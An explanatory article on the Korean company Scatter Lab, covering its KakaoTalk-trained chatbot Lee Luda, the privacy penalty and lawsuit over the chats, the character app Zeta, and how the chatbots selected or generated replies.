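# Scatter Lab's Pingpong dialogue platform, Lee Luda and Zeta

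## Scatter Lab and its products, from chat analysis to Zeta

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, developed software for everyday conversation under the brand Pingpong (핑퐁). The company used the name for its conversation models, the service that let outside developers use them, and the research team that built them. It trained the models on private chats from KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging app, which people had uploaded to its relationship-advice services. The best-known product was Lee Luda (이루다, also written Iruda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, which the company launched in December 2020 and withdrew in January 2021. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's data protection authority, later penalised the company over its handling of the chats.

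Scatter Lab survived the episode and grew. Its character app Zeta (제타) had about 1.5 million monthly users in September 2026, roughly a quarter of them aged 19 or under. The company's record with Pingpong is therefore relevant to a service that many teenagers now use.

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with a person, usually in text. Most chatbots now run on a language model, a program that has processed a large amount of text and uses it to estimate which words or sentences are likely to follow others. A model's owner can let other companies use it through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and gets an answer. For example, a shop's app could send a customer's message to the model owner's servers and display the reply, without the shop needing a copy of the model.

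### Text At, Ginger and Science of Love

Kim Jong-yoon founded Scatter Lab in August 2011, the year he graduated from Yonsei University in Seoul. The company grew out of a project from his last semester. According to Singapore Management University's *TextAt* (2015), a page students compiled for a study trip to Korean startups, Kim wanted to know how a girl felt about him and thought their messages might give him a more scientific answer.

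The project became Text At, and a test version was online by 2011. It drew so many visitors that the site went down, and nobody on Kim's small team had run a commercial service before. Hwang Sung-gu, an engineer who had spent four years on the mail systems of the web portal Daum, was preparing his own startup in the next room of the same business centre. He recalled in 요즘IT's *[인터뷰] 황성구 스캐터랩 CTO “관계의 가치를 기술로 구현하고 싶은 분들을 환영합니다*, an interview for a Korean technology site, that he agreed to help for one month. He joined in 2012 as co-founder and head of technology and was still there a decade later. Two of Kim's high-school friends completed the founding team.

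Text At launched officially in 2013. A user answered a few background questions and uploaded a thread of messages from KakaoTalk or Line, another messaging app. The thread included messages from the other person, who was not the customer. Text At returned graphs and a report on the relationship between the two people, and a more thorough report cost extra. The team had analysed 1.2 billion messages to build it. The students reported that the team was confident the system could predict the emotional patterns in a conversation, but they gave no accuracy figure.

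Ginger followed in 2015, and users no longer had to upload anything. Scatter Lab made it with VCNC, the company behind Between, a messaging app for couples. Users logged in with a Between account, and Ginger then monitored the couple's chat as it happened. It recorded keywords, locations, topics, reply times and message lengths, and turned them into cards that reminded the user of things the partner had mentioned. The startup news site beSUCCESS reported that Ginger also generated emotional replies of its own. If so, it would have been an early step from analysing chats towards taking part in them, but the students' page describes only the cards. Around this time, SoftBank Ventures and KTB each invested 650 million won in the company, for a first large funding round of 1.3 billion won.

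Science of Love (연애의 과학) reused the idea behind Text At. People exported their KakaoTalk chats as text and uploaded them, and the app analysed the chats and gave advice on the relationship. It was the most important of the three services for the later chatbots because it left Scatter Lab with a very large archive. According to *이루다 Overview*, a set of slides by Yoon (2023), a researcher at Hanyang University, Science of Love collected 10 billion KakaoTalk messages in Korean and another billion Line messages in Japanese. The app outlived the first Lee Luda, and one of the company's three teams was still working on it when Hwang gave his interview around 2022.

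### Pingpong and Lee Luda

Small talk poses problems for a program that booking a table does not. Yoon's slides list several: many different replies can suit the same message, speakers often have no clear purpose, and a sensible answer may depend on an endless amount of context, including common sense. They also list a practical obstacle, the shortage of conversation data, which troubled Scatter Lab less than most. 김 (2019) mentioned the company's archive in the title of a talk at the PyCon Korea programming conference, *100억건의 카카오톡 데이터로 똑똑한 일상대화 인공지능 만들기* ("Building a smart everyday-conversation AI with 10 billion KakaoTalk messages").

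Scatter Lab called the models that came out of this work Pingpong and offered them to developers as an API. A program could send Pingpong a user's message and receive a reply to display, so developers could add small talk to their programs without having a collection of conversations or knowing how to train a model on one.

The company also wanted its own chatbot, and Hwang worked on Lee Luda from 2019. Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*, a Korea Times article by Lee, reported more than 750,000 users within three weeks, over 80 percent of them teenagers. It also reported that the chatbot learned from "some 100 billion" KakaoTalk messages, ten times the number in the slides and in the conference talk. A translation error would explain the difference, because Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million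 (억), and the 100억 in the Korean title is 10 billion.

Scatter Lab announced on 12 January 2021 that it was temporarily suspending Lee Luda after the chatbot had made hateful remarks about minorities. Lee Luda did not officially return until autumn 2022.

### Luda 2.0, Kang Da-on and the business market

Scatter Lab officially released the rebuilt chatbot, Luda 2.0, on 27 October 2022, on a messaging app called Nutty instead of Facebook Messenger. Luda was still meant to be a friend to chat with. Asia Business Daily's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* compared its response with ChatGPT's when a user said there was no time even to eat. ChatGPT suggested simple foods and cooking in advance, while Luda's reply called for the user's boss to come out and answer for it. Users spent an average of about 16 minutes a day with Luda. Hwang said that 30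 percent of users played a word-chain game with the chatbot, a feature the engineers had helped to plan. Scatter Lab reported on its 2024 recruitment page that Luda had had about 2 million users and more than a billion conversations, without separating the old version from the new.

The company added a second character, Kang Da-on, a 25-year-old male art student with an attentive and comforting manner. Diovisual, a studio that makes virtual people, gave him a human-looking face, and he had an Instagram account with posts about his daily life.

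In April 2023 the mobile operator SK Telecom bought a stake in Scatter Lab for 15 billion won (about 11.2 million dollars), more than eleven times the SoftBank and KTB round. SK Telecom wanted its digital assistant, A. (pronounced "A dot"), to hold friendlier conversations. The two companies agreed to build an empathetic conversation service for A. and to develop a large language model together (Shin, 2023, *SK Telecom invests in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab*). By 2024 Scatter Lab reported total funding of 34 million dollars, with the game companies NCSoft and Krafton among its investors.

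Scatter Lab reused the Pingpong name for its next business product, PingPong Studio, which opened in September 2023. The Studio went beyond an API for small talk by helping client companies make and run their own characters. It covered everything from writing training data to testing the result, and it included tools to keep characters from using abusive or hateful language. Making a character with a persona as definite as Luda's took two to three months. The Studio ran on PingPong-1, a small language model. Small models cost less to fine-tune (train further on data from one task or for one character), and Scatter Lab sold the Studio partly on that saving.

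SK Telecom, the Studio's first partner, used the platform for A. Friends, a set of characters inside its assistant that included Gil Bitna, a fearless job seeker, and Kang Haru, who was warm and caring. Kim said he hoped to sell to the gaming, entertainment, commerce, education and mental health care industries next. Scatter Lab instead became profitable through a consumer product.

### Zeta

Zeta opened to the public in April 2024. It lets users create their own characters, unlike Luda, which was a single character with one personality. A user invents a character and a world for it, or picks a character that someone else has published, and then plays the protagonist of a story by typing what happens next. The AI writes the replies. Financial News' *Scatter Lab, Achieves Profit for 3 Consecutive Quarters* (2025) compared using Zeta to living through a web novel, a form of serial fiction popular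 on Korean phones. Zeta accepted users from the age of 14, and after six months it held about 1.4 million characters, according to Ko (2024) in *S.Korean AI content platform Zeta surpasses 1 mn users*.

Scatter Lab has since moved Zeta from plain text towards something more like a game. By mid-2025, users could press a button for a picture of the current scene or hear a character's lines spoken aloud. Scatter Lab added a "visual novel" mode in September 2026. *스캐터랩 '제타', AI 캐릭터 대화 따라 표정·배경 바뀐다*, by the ZDNet Korea reporter 이 (2026), describes a mode in which characters change expression and the background changes with the setting. Players choose between options and roll dice, and the AI draws new characters as they enter the story.

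Zeta makes money from subscriptions and in-app purchases, and users can sell outfits they design for characters to other users. According to its own announced figures, Scatter Lab had its first profitable quarter at the end of 2024 and two more in the first half of 2025, with recent quarterly sales of about 5.2 billion won and an operating profit of just under 900 million won, a margin of 17 percent. The company attributed part of the profit to running Zeta on its own language model, Spotwrite-1, instead of renting another company's through an API. A year later, 이데일리's *한 달 40시간 푹 빠졌다”… 챗GPT 누르고 네이버웹툰 턱밑까지 온 ‘제타’* (2026) still treated Zeta as a leading example of a profitable generative AI service.

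Zeta entered Japan, its first foreign market, in May 2024. Scatter Lab's monthly revenue there passed 1.1 billion won for the first time in December 2025, DigitalToday (2026) reported from a company announcement. Daily revenue in early January 2026 was about 75 million won, twice December's average, and the company forecast more than 20 billion won for the year. Kim said that revenue and user numbers in Japan had overtaken those in South Korea. Scatter Lab then ran a closed test in the United States, The Investor reported, and by September 2026 Zeta was operating in all three countries. By then the company had two chief executives, Kim and Park Se-woong. In July, 이데일리's *제타, '한일 크리에이터 콘테스트' 개최...총상금 1억원* (2026) announced the company's first international contest for creators, which offered 100 million won in prizes to people in South Korea and Japan.

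New downloads of Zeta from Apple's App Store stopped in November 2026. According to *애플 심사 강화에 다운 막힌 '제타'?* (이, 2026), existing users could still use the app and pay through it, and new users could use the web version.

Zeta's size depends on what is counted. Some figures come from Scatter Lab and some from Mobile Index, a Korean service that measures app use. Two Democratic Party legislators, Hwang Jung-a and Kim Woo-young, released others in October 2026. *AI챗봇 미성년 캐릭터 성폭력 묘사에 필터 우회법까지 제시* (강, 2026) reports user numbers that Hwang obtained from the company. *'관계형 AI'에 빠져든 1020… 과몰입·유해 대화 노출 주의보* (최 and 장, 2026) reports hours of use from data that Kim presented at a parliamentary hearing.

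| Period | Figure | Origin of the data | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 1 million users since launch | Scatter Lab | Ko |
| June 2025 | 3 million users since launch; 1.1 million monthly users | Scatter Lab | Financial News |
| First half of 2026 | 1.29 million monthly users on average | Mobile Index | 이 |
| End of September 2026 | 1.48 million monthly users, 380,000 of them aged 19 or under | Scatter Lab, through Hwang Jung-a | 강 |
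| September 2026 | Over 13 million sign-ups worldwide since launch | Scatter Lab | 이 |
| Month not given | About 110 million hours of use a month, over twice ChatGPT's | Kim Woo-young | 최 and 장 |

The monthly user numbers are a better guide to how many people use Zeta than the sign-up total, which includes everyone who ever registered. The sign-up total more than quadrupled in a period when reported monthly users rose by about a third. The two monthly numbers for 2026 are reasonably close, although they come from different sources.

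최 and 장 don't say which month or country the hours cover. Their comparison implies a ChatGPT total of 55 million hours or less, which is far too low to be worldwide because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure is therefore almost certainly national, most likely for South Korea. *Gen Z picks Zeta* (Jie, 2025) had already reported in November 2025 that the Korean analytics firm Wiseapp ranked Zeta ahead of ChatGPT as South Korea's most-used AI chatbot.

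If the Zeta hours and the 1.48 million monthly users are also Korean figures, the average user spends about 74 hours a month in the app, or two and a half hours a day. This is consistent with Scatter Lab's claim of more than two hours a day on its recruitment page in 2024. It is not consistent with the 40 hours a month in the July 2026 headline in 이데일리, because 1.48 million people would then total only about 59 million hours. Even 40 hours a month is well over an hour a day, compared with 16 minutes for Luda.

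Nearly nine in ten Zeta users are in their teens or twenties, according to data that Kim Woo-young released. Ko reported in October 2024 that the share was already 87 percent and that 65 percent of users were female. The 380,000 users aged 19 or under make up about 26 percent of the monthly total, which suggests that people in their twenties are the largest group and teenagers the second largest.

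## The KakaoTalk conversations and the privacy case

Lee Luda answered people with sentences that real KakaoTalk users had written to each other. Many Science of Love customers did not learn that Scatter Lab had used their chats this way until the January 2021 controversy. The PIPC opened an investigation that month and penalised the company in April. Four years later, a group of users won damages in court.

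### From an uploaded chat to a reply

Scatter Lab kept the chats that customers of Text At and Science of Love uploaded for analysis. By 김's 2019 conference talk, it had about 10 billion messages.

From February 2020 to January 2021, the company used this archive to develop and run Lee Luda. It trained the dialogue model on about 9.4 billion sentences from about 600,000 users, according to *South Korea*, an account of the PIPC's findings by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank. It then stored about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties as Luda's response database. When someone wrote to Luda, the software picked one of these sentences as the reply.

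The PIPC's count supports the company's figure of 10 billion over the 100 billion in Lee's Korea Times article. English reports also differ on the unit. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) gives 9.4 billion "conversations". *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021) uses the Korean term 대화문장, "conversation sentences", which would mean far less text. If the unit is sentences, the average user's uploads contributed nearly 16,000.

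### Whose consent the company had

The privacy policies of Text At and Science of Love listed "new service development" as a purpose for which Scatter Lab could use personal data. Anyone who logged in counted as having agreed. Park explains that the company therefore treated its customers as having consented to the use of their chats in Lee Luda.

A KakaoTalk export contains both sides of a conversation, including messages from the other person, who had not agreed to share them. A man who uploaded a chat with his girlfriend also handed over her messages, and she might never have heard of the app. Scatter Lab therefore held messages from more people than its 600,000 users. If most users uploaded a chat with someone who was not a user, the total was over a million.

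It is unclear whether the response database contained only sentences written by customers. Scatter Lab chose the sentences by the writer's age and sex. If it drew on both sides of the chats, a woman's messages could have become Luda's replies because her boyfriend had submitted their chat to find out whether she liked him.

When the investigation began, the partners' consent was one of the main issues, as Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*. It received much less attention in the outcome. The PIPC found that Scatter Lab had failed to inform "data subjects" clearly and obtain their consent. "Data subjects" could include the partners, but the PIPC's reported reasoning concerns what the apps' users could have expected.

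### The company's defence

Scatter Lab issued its first official apology, for careless data management, at about 11 p.m. on 13 January 2021, but maintained that there was "no legal issue" with consent. It offered to delete the data of users who asked, but many users wanted it to destroy all of the KakaoTalk data. Four civil society groups, including People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, called the affair a disaster and demanded clearer laws.

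Two days later the company made a more technical argument, which Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. The company said the response database consisted of separate sentences without identifying details. It also said there was "absolutely no risk" of a leak because the model had learned only patterns of conversation and stored data as vectors.

Language models convert sentences into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that they can compare them by calculation. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. A person couldn't read the original message from these numbers, so the argument has some merit for the model. It doesn't apply to the response database, where Scatter Lab stored sentences in readable form so that Luda could send them. A stranger could therefore receive the exact words of a message that a real woman had sent to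 her boyfriend.

Splitting the chats into single sentences gave people some protection. If Luda said it was tired, nobody could tell who had originally written the sentence. However, a single sentence can contain a name, a workplace or an address, and even without these, someone who knows the writer may recognise a phrase. The company's defence therefore depended on how thoroughly it had removed identifying details.

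The PIPC found that Scatter Lab had neither deleted nor encrypted the names, mobile numbers and addresses in the 9.4 billion sentences of training data. The company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, gave a different account of the database in 채 (2021), *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, an interview published that August. He said the company had removed all letters and numbers from it to keep out passwords, bank accounts, phone numbers and addresses. He presumably meant Latin letters, since removing Korean letters as well would have left no text. Such a filter would remove phone numbers typed in digits, but not names or neighbourhoods written in Korean script.

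Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* reports that users said they had seen phone numbers and addresses in their conversations with Luda. Kim disputed the evidence, saying that about 20 screenshots had caused the controversy and that 19 of them were "either manipulated or mosaics". If "mosaics" meant images with parts blurred, the blurring does little to discredit them, because a considerate person would hide a stranger's phone number before posting it. Kim's count also leaves one screenshot unexplained. The 20 screenshots are a very small sample of what Luda wrote to the 820,000 people who Kim said had talked to it.

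### The chats on GitHub

The clearest evidence of exposure came from GitHub, a code-sharing site where Scatter Lab posted AI models in October 2019 and left them up until January 2021. The files included KakaoTalk messages that the company had extracted for internal tests.

The PIPC counted 1,431 sentences containing 22 first names and 34 place names, along with people's gender and whether they were friends or a couple. The places were as specific as a city district (*gu*) or a neighbourhood (*dong*). The Future of Privacy Forum mistranslated this as excluding districts and neighbourhoods, but Park's Korean text clearly includes them.

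Scatter Lab's count was higher, at about 1,700 sentences from 100 sessions. The company said the software that automatically removed real names had missed some. If a session was a continuous exchange, as the term normally implies, each one contained 14 to 17 sentences on average, and readers could follow what two people had said to each other. The company's argument about isolated sentences would then not apply to this material.

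The company made the page private after the exposure came to light. This prevented new downloads but did not remove copies people had made in the previous 15 months. The exposed messages were very few compared with the 9.4 billion sentences in the training data, but because the page had been public, the PIPC did not have to infer from Luda's behaviour whether outsiders could have seen them.

### The PIPC's decision

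Investigators from the PIPC and the Korea Internet & Security Agency visited Scatter Lab's office on 13 January 2021. The PIPC announced its decision on 28 April. It found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act, ordered the company to correct its practices and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (92,900 dollars), made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won fine.

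The violations below follow the list that Jo gave in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*.

| Where | What Scatter Lab did |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Kept the data of members who had left |
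| Text At and Science of Love | Failed to destroy or separately store the data of users inactive for over a year |
| Lee Luda | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Lee Luda | Used KakaoTalk sentences for training and operation, beyond the purpose of collection |
| GitHub | Published pseudonymised data with details that could identify people |
| Product not specified | Failed to inform people clearly and obtain their consent |

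Half of the violations involve only the relationship apps and would have been unlawful even if Scatter Lab had never made a chatbot. The company's failure to delete old data also made its later use more serious, because someone who had closed a Science of Love account could reasonably have assumed that the chats were gone.

The PIPC's most important finding was that users who logged in to an app that analysed their chats had not thereby consented to a service that might reveal those chats to other people. It held that they could not have foreseen Lee Luda from the words "new service development". It added that such a use limited people's control over their information and could harm them in ways they could not predict. The PIPC's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said the case made clear that a company could not freely reuse data from one service in another without explicit consent.

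Amendments to Korean privacy law had created another possible legal basis besides consent, through special rules for pseudonymised data. A company pseudonymises data by removing or replacing identifying details so that nobody can link the data to a person without extra information. In Park's reading, the rules allowed companies to do this to develop new services. Scatter Lab was poorly placed to rely on them, because the PIPC found that it had not pseudonymised the data before training.

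Scatter Lab had filtered some, but not all, names out of the GitHub samples. Article 28-2(2) of the act forbids anyone who gives pseudonymised data to a third party from including information that could identify a person. The PIPC applied this rule to the names, places and relationships in the samples, which the company had made available to anyone who visited the page.

Park, a partner at the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, was sympathetic to companies that work with large amounts of text. A company often doesn't know what it will build when it collects data, and it is hard to go back to every user once it does. It therefore describes its purposes vaguely, which can make the consent invalid. Pseudonymisation is also difficult, because personal details can appear anywhere in a chat and no method reliably finds all of them. Park argued that a company should not be punished for missing some details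 unless it did so intentionally or through gross negligence.

That argument works better for the GitHub samples, where a filter had failed, than for the training data, where the PIPC found no attempt at removal. Park also considered a regulatory sandbox, which exempts new products from certain rules for a limited time, but concluded that sandboxes were a poor fit for rules that protect individual rights. He preferred legislation setting out which uses of data are fair.

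Yoon Jong-in said that experts disagreed about the case and that the PIPC had debated it more intensely than any before. The commission promised AI companies on-site advice and a checklist for handling personal data.

Yonhap reported that Scatter Lab had collected data from 48,000 children under 14 through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love and 39,000 through Lee Luda. The total is 207,000, but this may double-count children who used more than one service. None of the services had an age limit for signing up. After the decision, the company said it would restrict its services for children under 14, and 14 later became the minimum age for Zeta.

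The penalty came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users affected. None of that money went to them, and anyone who wanted compensation had to sue.

### The users' lawsuit

Science of Love users were already preparing a lawsuit when Scatter Lab apologised. They organised it through a Korean website for joint lawsuits, with the law firm Taerim representing them. People had to sign up to take part, and 286 had applied by the evening of 21 January 2021, although English-language summaries call the case a class action.

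The plaintiffs first asked the court to preserve both the 100 million sentences and the full archive of about 10 billion messages as evidence. Scatter Lab had promised to delete Luda's database and model, as many of its critics wanted, but the plaintiffs needed the database to show that their messages were in it. They planned to claim damages once the PIPC had reported its findings.

The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users on 12 June 2025. It found that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain clear and meaningful consent, according to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The court also rejected Scatter Lab's claims that its pseudonymisation was sufficient and that training the model counted as scientific research, which would have made consent unnecessary. If the court had accepted the research argument, other companies could have cited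 it to train commercial chatbots on private messages without the writers' consent.

The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 won (73 dollars) and 400,000 won, and Scatter Lab appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as under appeal, and there appears to have been no ruling on the appeal since.

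The immediate cost to Scatter Lab was modest. If all 286 early applicants had received the maximum award, the company would have owed about 114 million won, slightly more than the PIPC's penalties. The legal risk is greater because the plaintiffs were a tiny fraction of the people whose chats the company used. Paying the minimum award to all 600,000 users would cost 60 billion won, nearly three years of sales at the company's mid-2025 rate.

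### The promised deletion and the data for Luda 2.0

On 15 January 2021, Scatter Lab promised to destroy Luda's response database and conversation model once the official investigations had ended. The promise did not cover the chats used to make them, which would stay on the company's servers unless a user asked for deletion. Scatter Lab said it would not use those chats in future conversation models.

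By August, according to 채, Scatter Lab said it had erased all the databases and conversations it had collected to develop Luda. This claim goes further than the January promise if "conversations" includes the original uploads. The company's statement is the only evidence of the deletion. It is unclear how Scatter Lab reconciled the deletion with the plaintiffs' request to preserve the same data.

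The company still relied on Science of Love for the data behind Luda 2.0. Kim said in the same interview that it had rewritten the app's terms and was asking users again for permission to collect their conversations and use them as data. This addressed the PIPC's objection to the old clause if the new request described the chatbot plainly. Kim did not mention asking the other people in the chats for permission. He also did not say whether the new permission covered only new uploads or also older chats, which the company had said in January it would not use again.

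Kim said the new de-identification process was stricter than the government recommended and that outside experts regularly evaluated it. He acknowledged that no amount of filtering would be enough if users could not accept the result, so the company had decided that the new Luda should not repeat any sentence from its database. In Kim's example, the chatbot would turn the stored sentence "I'm still doing this" into "I'm working hard".

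This change was more important than a better filter, because a chatbot that always composed new sentences would not repeat a private message word for word, as the old Luda could. Such a chatbot could still reproduce a name or another detail if the company had failed to remove it from the training data. Scatter Lab also still needed valid consent for the training, because it continued to learn from private chats. Kim was describing work in progress, more than a year before the official release of Luda 2.0.

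Zeta's users write to AI characters, so an ordinary conversation does not include another person's private messages. The PIPC's reasoning about purpose would still matter if Scatter Lab trained models on these conversations with users' consent as its legal basis. The company would have to explain that use clearly, and a general reference to new services would not be enough.

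## How the system produced its replies

The original Lee Luda picked each reply from a database of stored sentences, a method called response selection. Luda 2.0 instead used a generative model, a language model that writes a new reply piece by piece. Zeta also generates its replies.

### Response selection

Scatter Lab wrote on its blog in January 2021 that Luda used "an algorithm that finds the best responses depending on the context", according to Daum's *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*. Pingpong already worked this way when 백 (2019), a machine learning engineer at Scatter Lab, presented *Multi-Turn Response Selection for Chatbots with Deep Attention Matching Network* at a company seminar. The slides described Pingpong's current method as choosing the best of several prepared answers.

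In its simplest form, response selection starts by converting the recent conversation into a vector of numbers. The software has a vector of the same length for every sentence in the response database. To measure how well a sentence fits the conversation, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. This sum is called the dot product:

score = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + cₙrₙ

Here c is the vector for the conversation and r is the vector for a stored sentence. The chatbot sends the sentence with the highest score.

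To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a user writes "I failed my driving test" and the model converts this into (0.8, 0.6, 0.0). The database contains three possible replies.

| Stored sentence | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh no, you'll pass next time" | (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.72 + 0.30 + 0.00 | 1.02 |
| "Congratulations on passing!" | (−0.7, 0.8, 0.1) | −0.56 + 0.48 + 0.00 | −0.08 |
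| "Do you want to get chicken?" | (0.1, 0.0, 0.9) | 0.08 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 0.08 |

The chatbot sends the encouraging reply. The congratulatory reply is also about a test, but it scores badly because its first number, which stands for bad news in this example, is negative. A real model uses hundreds of numbers, most of which have no meaning a person could name.

The model learns from real exchanges which vectors to produce. Scatter Lab's *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020), a seminar by a Pingpong researcher about other scientists' work on document search, shows the procedure with four questions and the four documents that answer them. The model scores all 16 question-document pairs, and training adjusts it so that each question scores highest with its own document. Private chats suit the same procedure well because most messages come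 with the reply a person sent.

A model is usually more accurate when it processes the conversation and a candidate reply together, because it can compare them word by word. But it would have to run again for every candidate, and Luda had about 100 million. Scatter Lab's *Poly-encoders* (2020), another seminar, called this approach too slow for practical use. If the model encodes the conversation and the replies separately, the company can calculate the vectors for all stored replies in advance and encode only the conversation when a message arrives. Swanson, Yu and colleagues, in *Building a Production Model for Retrieval-Based Chatbots*, proposed this design for choosing replies from an approved list because it stays fast as the list grows.

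Search software can also find the closest vectors without checking every one. In the document-search experiments that the Pingpong researcher presented, such a search took 11.6 milliseconds. A keyword search followed by a model that processed the texts together took 1.42 seconds, which would be a noticeable delay in a chat.

### From Pingpong to Lee Luda

Yoon, who worked outside Scatter Lab, describes the company's models in slides that start with Dialogue-BERT, made in 2019. It was a version of BERT, a Google language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. Scatter Lab trained Dialogue-BERT only on conversations, which Yoon says worked best. The slides contrast a formal Wikipedia entry about a 16th-century admiral with two friends arranging to eat spicy rice cakes. The friends abbreviate words and run them together, and a model trained on encyclopedia articles would have had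 little such writing in its training data.

Scatter Lab fine-tuned Dialogue-BERT to find answers in three ways:

- **Similar messages:** The model looked for a stored message like the user's and returned the reply that went with it. A question about what to eat tonight could match a stored question about dinner, whose reply suggested black bean noodles.
- **Direct matching:** The model scored stored replies against the user's message.
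- **Reaction types:** The model chose one of 1,384 types of reaction, such as "sounds good" or "thank you".

Yoon rated similar messages highest for quality and lowest for coverage, presumably because many messages have no close match in a database. Reaction types had the opposite ratings. A reaction such as "Sounds good" fits many invitations but does little to keep a conversation going.

A chatbot also needs to take earlier messages into account. In an example from 백's slides, someone recommends a place as perfect, and a friend wants to go too. The place could be a holiday destination or a restaurant, but an earlier message about a hamburger at lunch indicates that it is a restaurant. 백's seminar was about the Deep Attention Matching network, which other researchers had designed to find such connections across several messages. The seminar shows that the company studied the network, but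 it doesn't establish that Luda used it.

According to Yoon, Scatter Lab based an early version of Luda on XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot from 2014. It then switched to a simpler two-step design, accepting some loss of performance. The software first retrieved promising sentences from the database, and a second model ranked them more carefully. For the ranking, Scatter Lab improved a poly-encoder, a type of model that its February 2020 seminar had covered. A poly-encoder keeps several vectors for the conversation and weights them differently for each candidate, so it is more accurate than a single dot product but still much faster than processing the conversation and each candidate together.

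Scatter Lab also changed how the software retrieved candidates. It had used TF-IDF, which compares texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. The new version compared vectors that represented meaning. In the document-search seminar, the researcher used the example of a question about who Tesla's "boss" is. A keyword search fails if the relevant documents all use a different word for the job.

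Yoon's figures show how the models changed. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a turn is one speaker's contribution to the conversation.

| Model | Parameters | Conversation it could process | How it was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue-BERT, 2019 | 100 million | 5 turns | Analysing messages and replies |
| Dialogue-BERT, 2020 | 400 million | 10 turns | Analysing messages and replies |
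| Last selection model before Luda Gen1 | 130 million | 15 turns | Selecting replies |
| Luda Gen1, 2022 | 2.3 billion | 30 turns | Writing replies |

The training data for Dialogue-BERT grew from 32 to 400 gigabytes between 2019 and 2020. The last selection model was smaller than the 2020 Dialogue-BERT, possibly because of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Yoon lists distillation among the company's methods but does not connect it to this model.

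### What selection did well and badly

Luda's replies sounded natural because real people had written them, with their own slang, abbreviations and typing habits. The model only had to select a suitable reply, which is easier than writing one, and Yoon noted that a small model could do this very well with a good database.

Yoon also considered selected replies easy to control, because a company can remove any bad sentences it finds in the database. Reading all 100 million at one per second would take a person more than three years nonstop, so Scatter Lab would have had to rely mostly on software to find them. Removing sentences also does not help when a reply is harmful only as an answer to a particular question. For example, "I think so" is harmless by itself but could express agreement with an offensive statement.

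Luda also had no stable facts about itself. Its sentences came from many women with different homes, jobs and families, and the software scored how well each sentence fitted the conversation, not whether it was true of Luda. If a user asked twice where it lived, it could give two different answers. Daum reported that when asked for its home address, Luda sent someone else's.

Scatter Lab tried to reduce the contradictions by removing sentences that were inconsistent with Luda's persona, along with duplicates and poor-quality text. This would remove a sentence about having three children, but it would be much less effective for details the company had never decided, such as whether Luda had a brother, because either answer would suit a 20-year-old student.

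### Luda Gen1

Scatter Lab announced three updates for the release of Luda 2.0 in October 2022: a generative model called Luda Gen1, extra training in friendly conversation and a feature for discussing photos. Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* reported these details from the company's announcement.

Luda Gen1 used the design of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI built to write text. Such a model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It estimates how likely each possible token is to come next, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

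P(reply) = P(w₁ | conversation) × P(w₂ | conversation, w₁) × P(w₃ | conversation, w₁, w₂) × …

Here w₁ is the first token of the reply, w₂ is the second, and the vertical bar means "given". Each token depends on the conversation and on everything the model has written so far, so Luda Gen1 could mention a detail from the user's message even if nobody had written a suitable sentence about it. It also received the time and profile information, which could help it avoid asking about lunch at midnight or getting its own age wrong.

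The new method needed more computing power because Luda Gen1 was about 18 times the size of the previous selection model, and a generative model has to run once for every token. Yoon also listed control as a weakness of generative models. With no database of replies from which to delete a bad sentence, a company has to change the model's behaviour through further training or check its output.

Lee reported that the new design "fundamentally blocks" Luda from using sentences written by humans, which goes further than Kim's 2021 plan to reword sentences from the database. The claim is too strong, because generative models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and a short sentence such as "I'm hungry" will match something a person has written.

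Scatter Lab called the extra training "relationship point fine-tuning". The company decided what brings people closer in conversation and added examples of it to the training data. Asia Business Daily described replies that expressed vivid emotions instead of giving the obvious answer. When a user said they were bad at singing, Luda replied that they weren't going to be a singer anyway and sang just for fun. Neither article gives the number of examples or says who wrote them.

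The third update, Photo Chat, let Luda recognise what was in a photo and respond to it. Scatter Lab released it as a beta.

### Tests of quality

The company tested Luda 2.0 against the previous model in a split test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. It ran from 4 to 23 October 2022. Lee reported these results for the new version:

- The number of messages per user each week was about 40 percent higher.
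- The share of users with more than 300 messages on their first day was 67 percent higher.
- Users took about 85 percent more screenshots of their conversations.
- Users sent over 63 percent more photos.

These large differences suggest that users found the new version more engaging, but they do not show which update was responsible. Photo Chat probably explains much of the increase in photos, and people take screenshots of strange replies as well as good ones. Lee did not report how many people took part.

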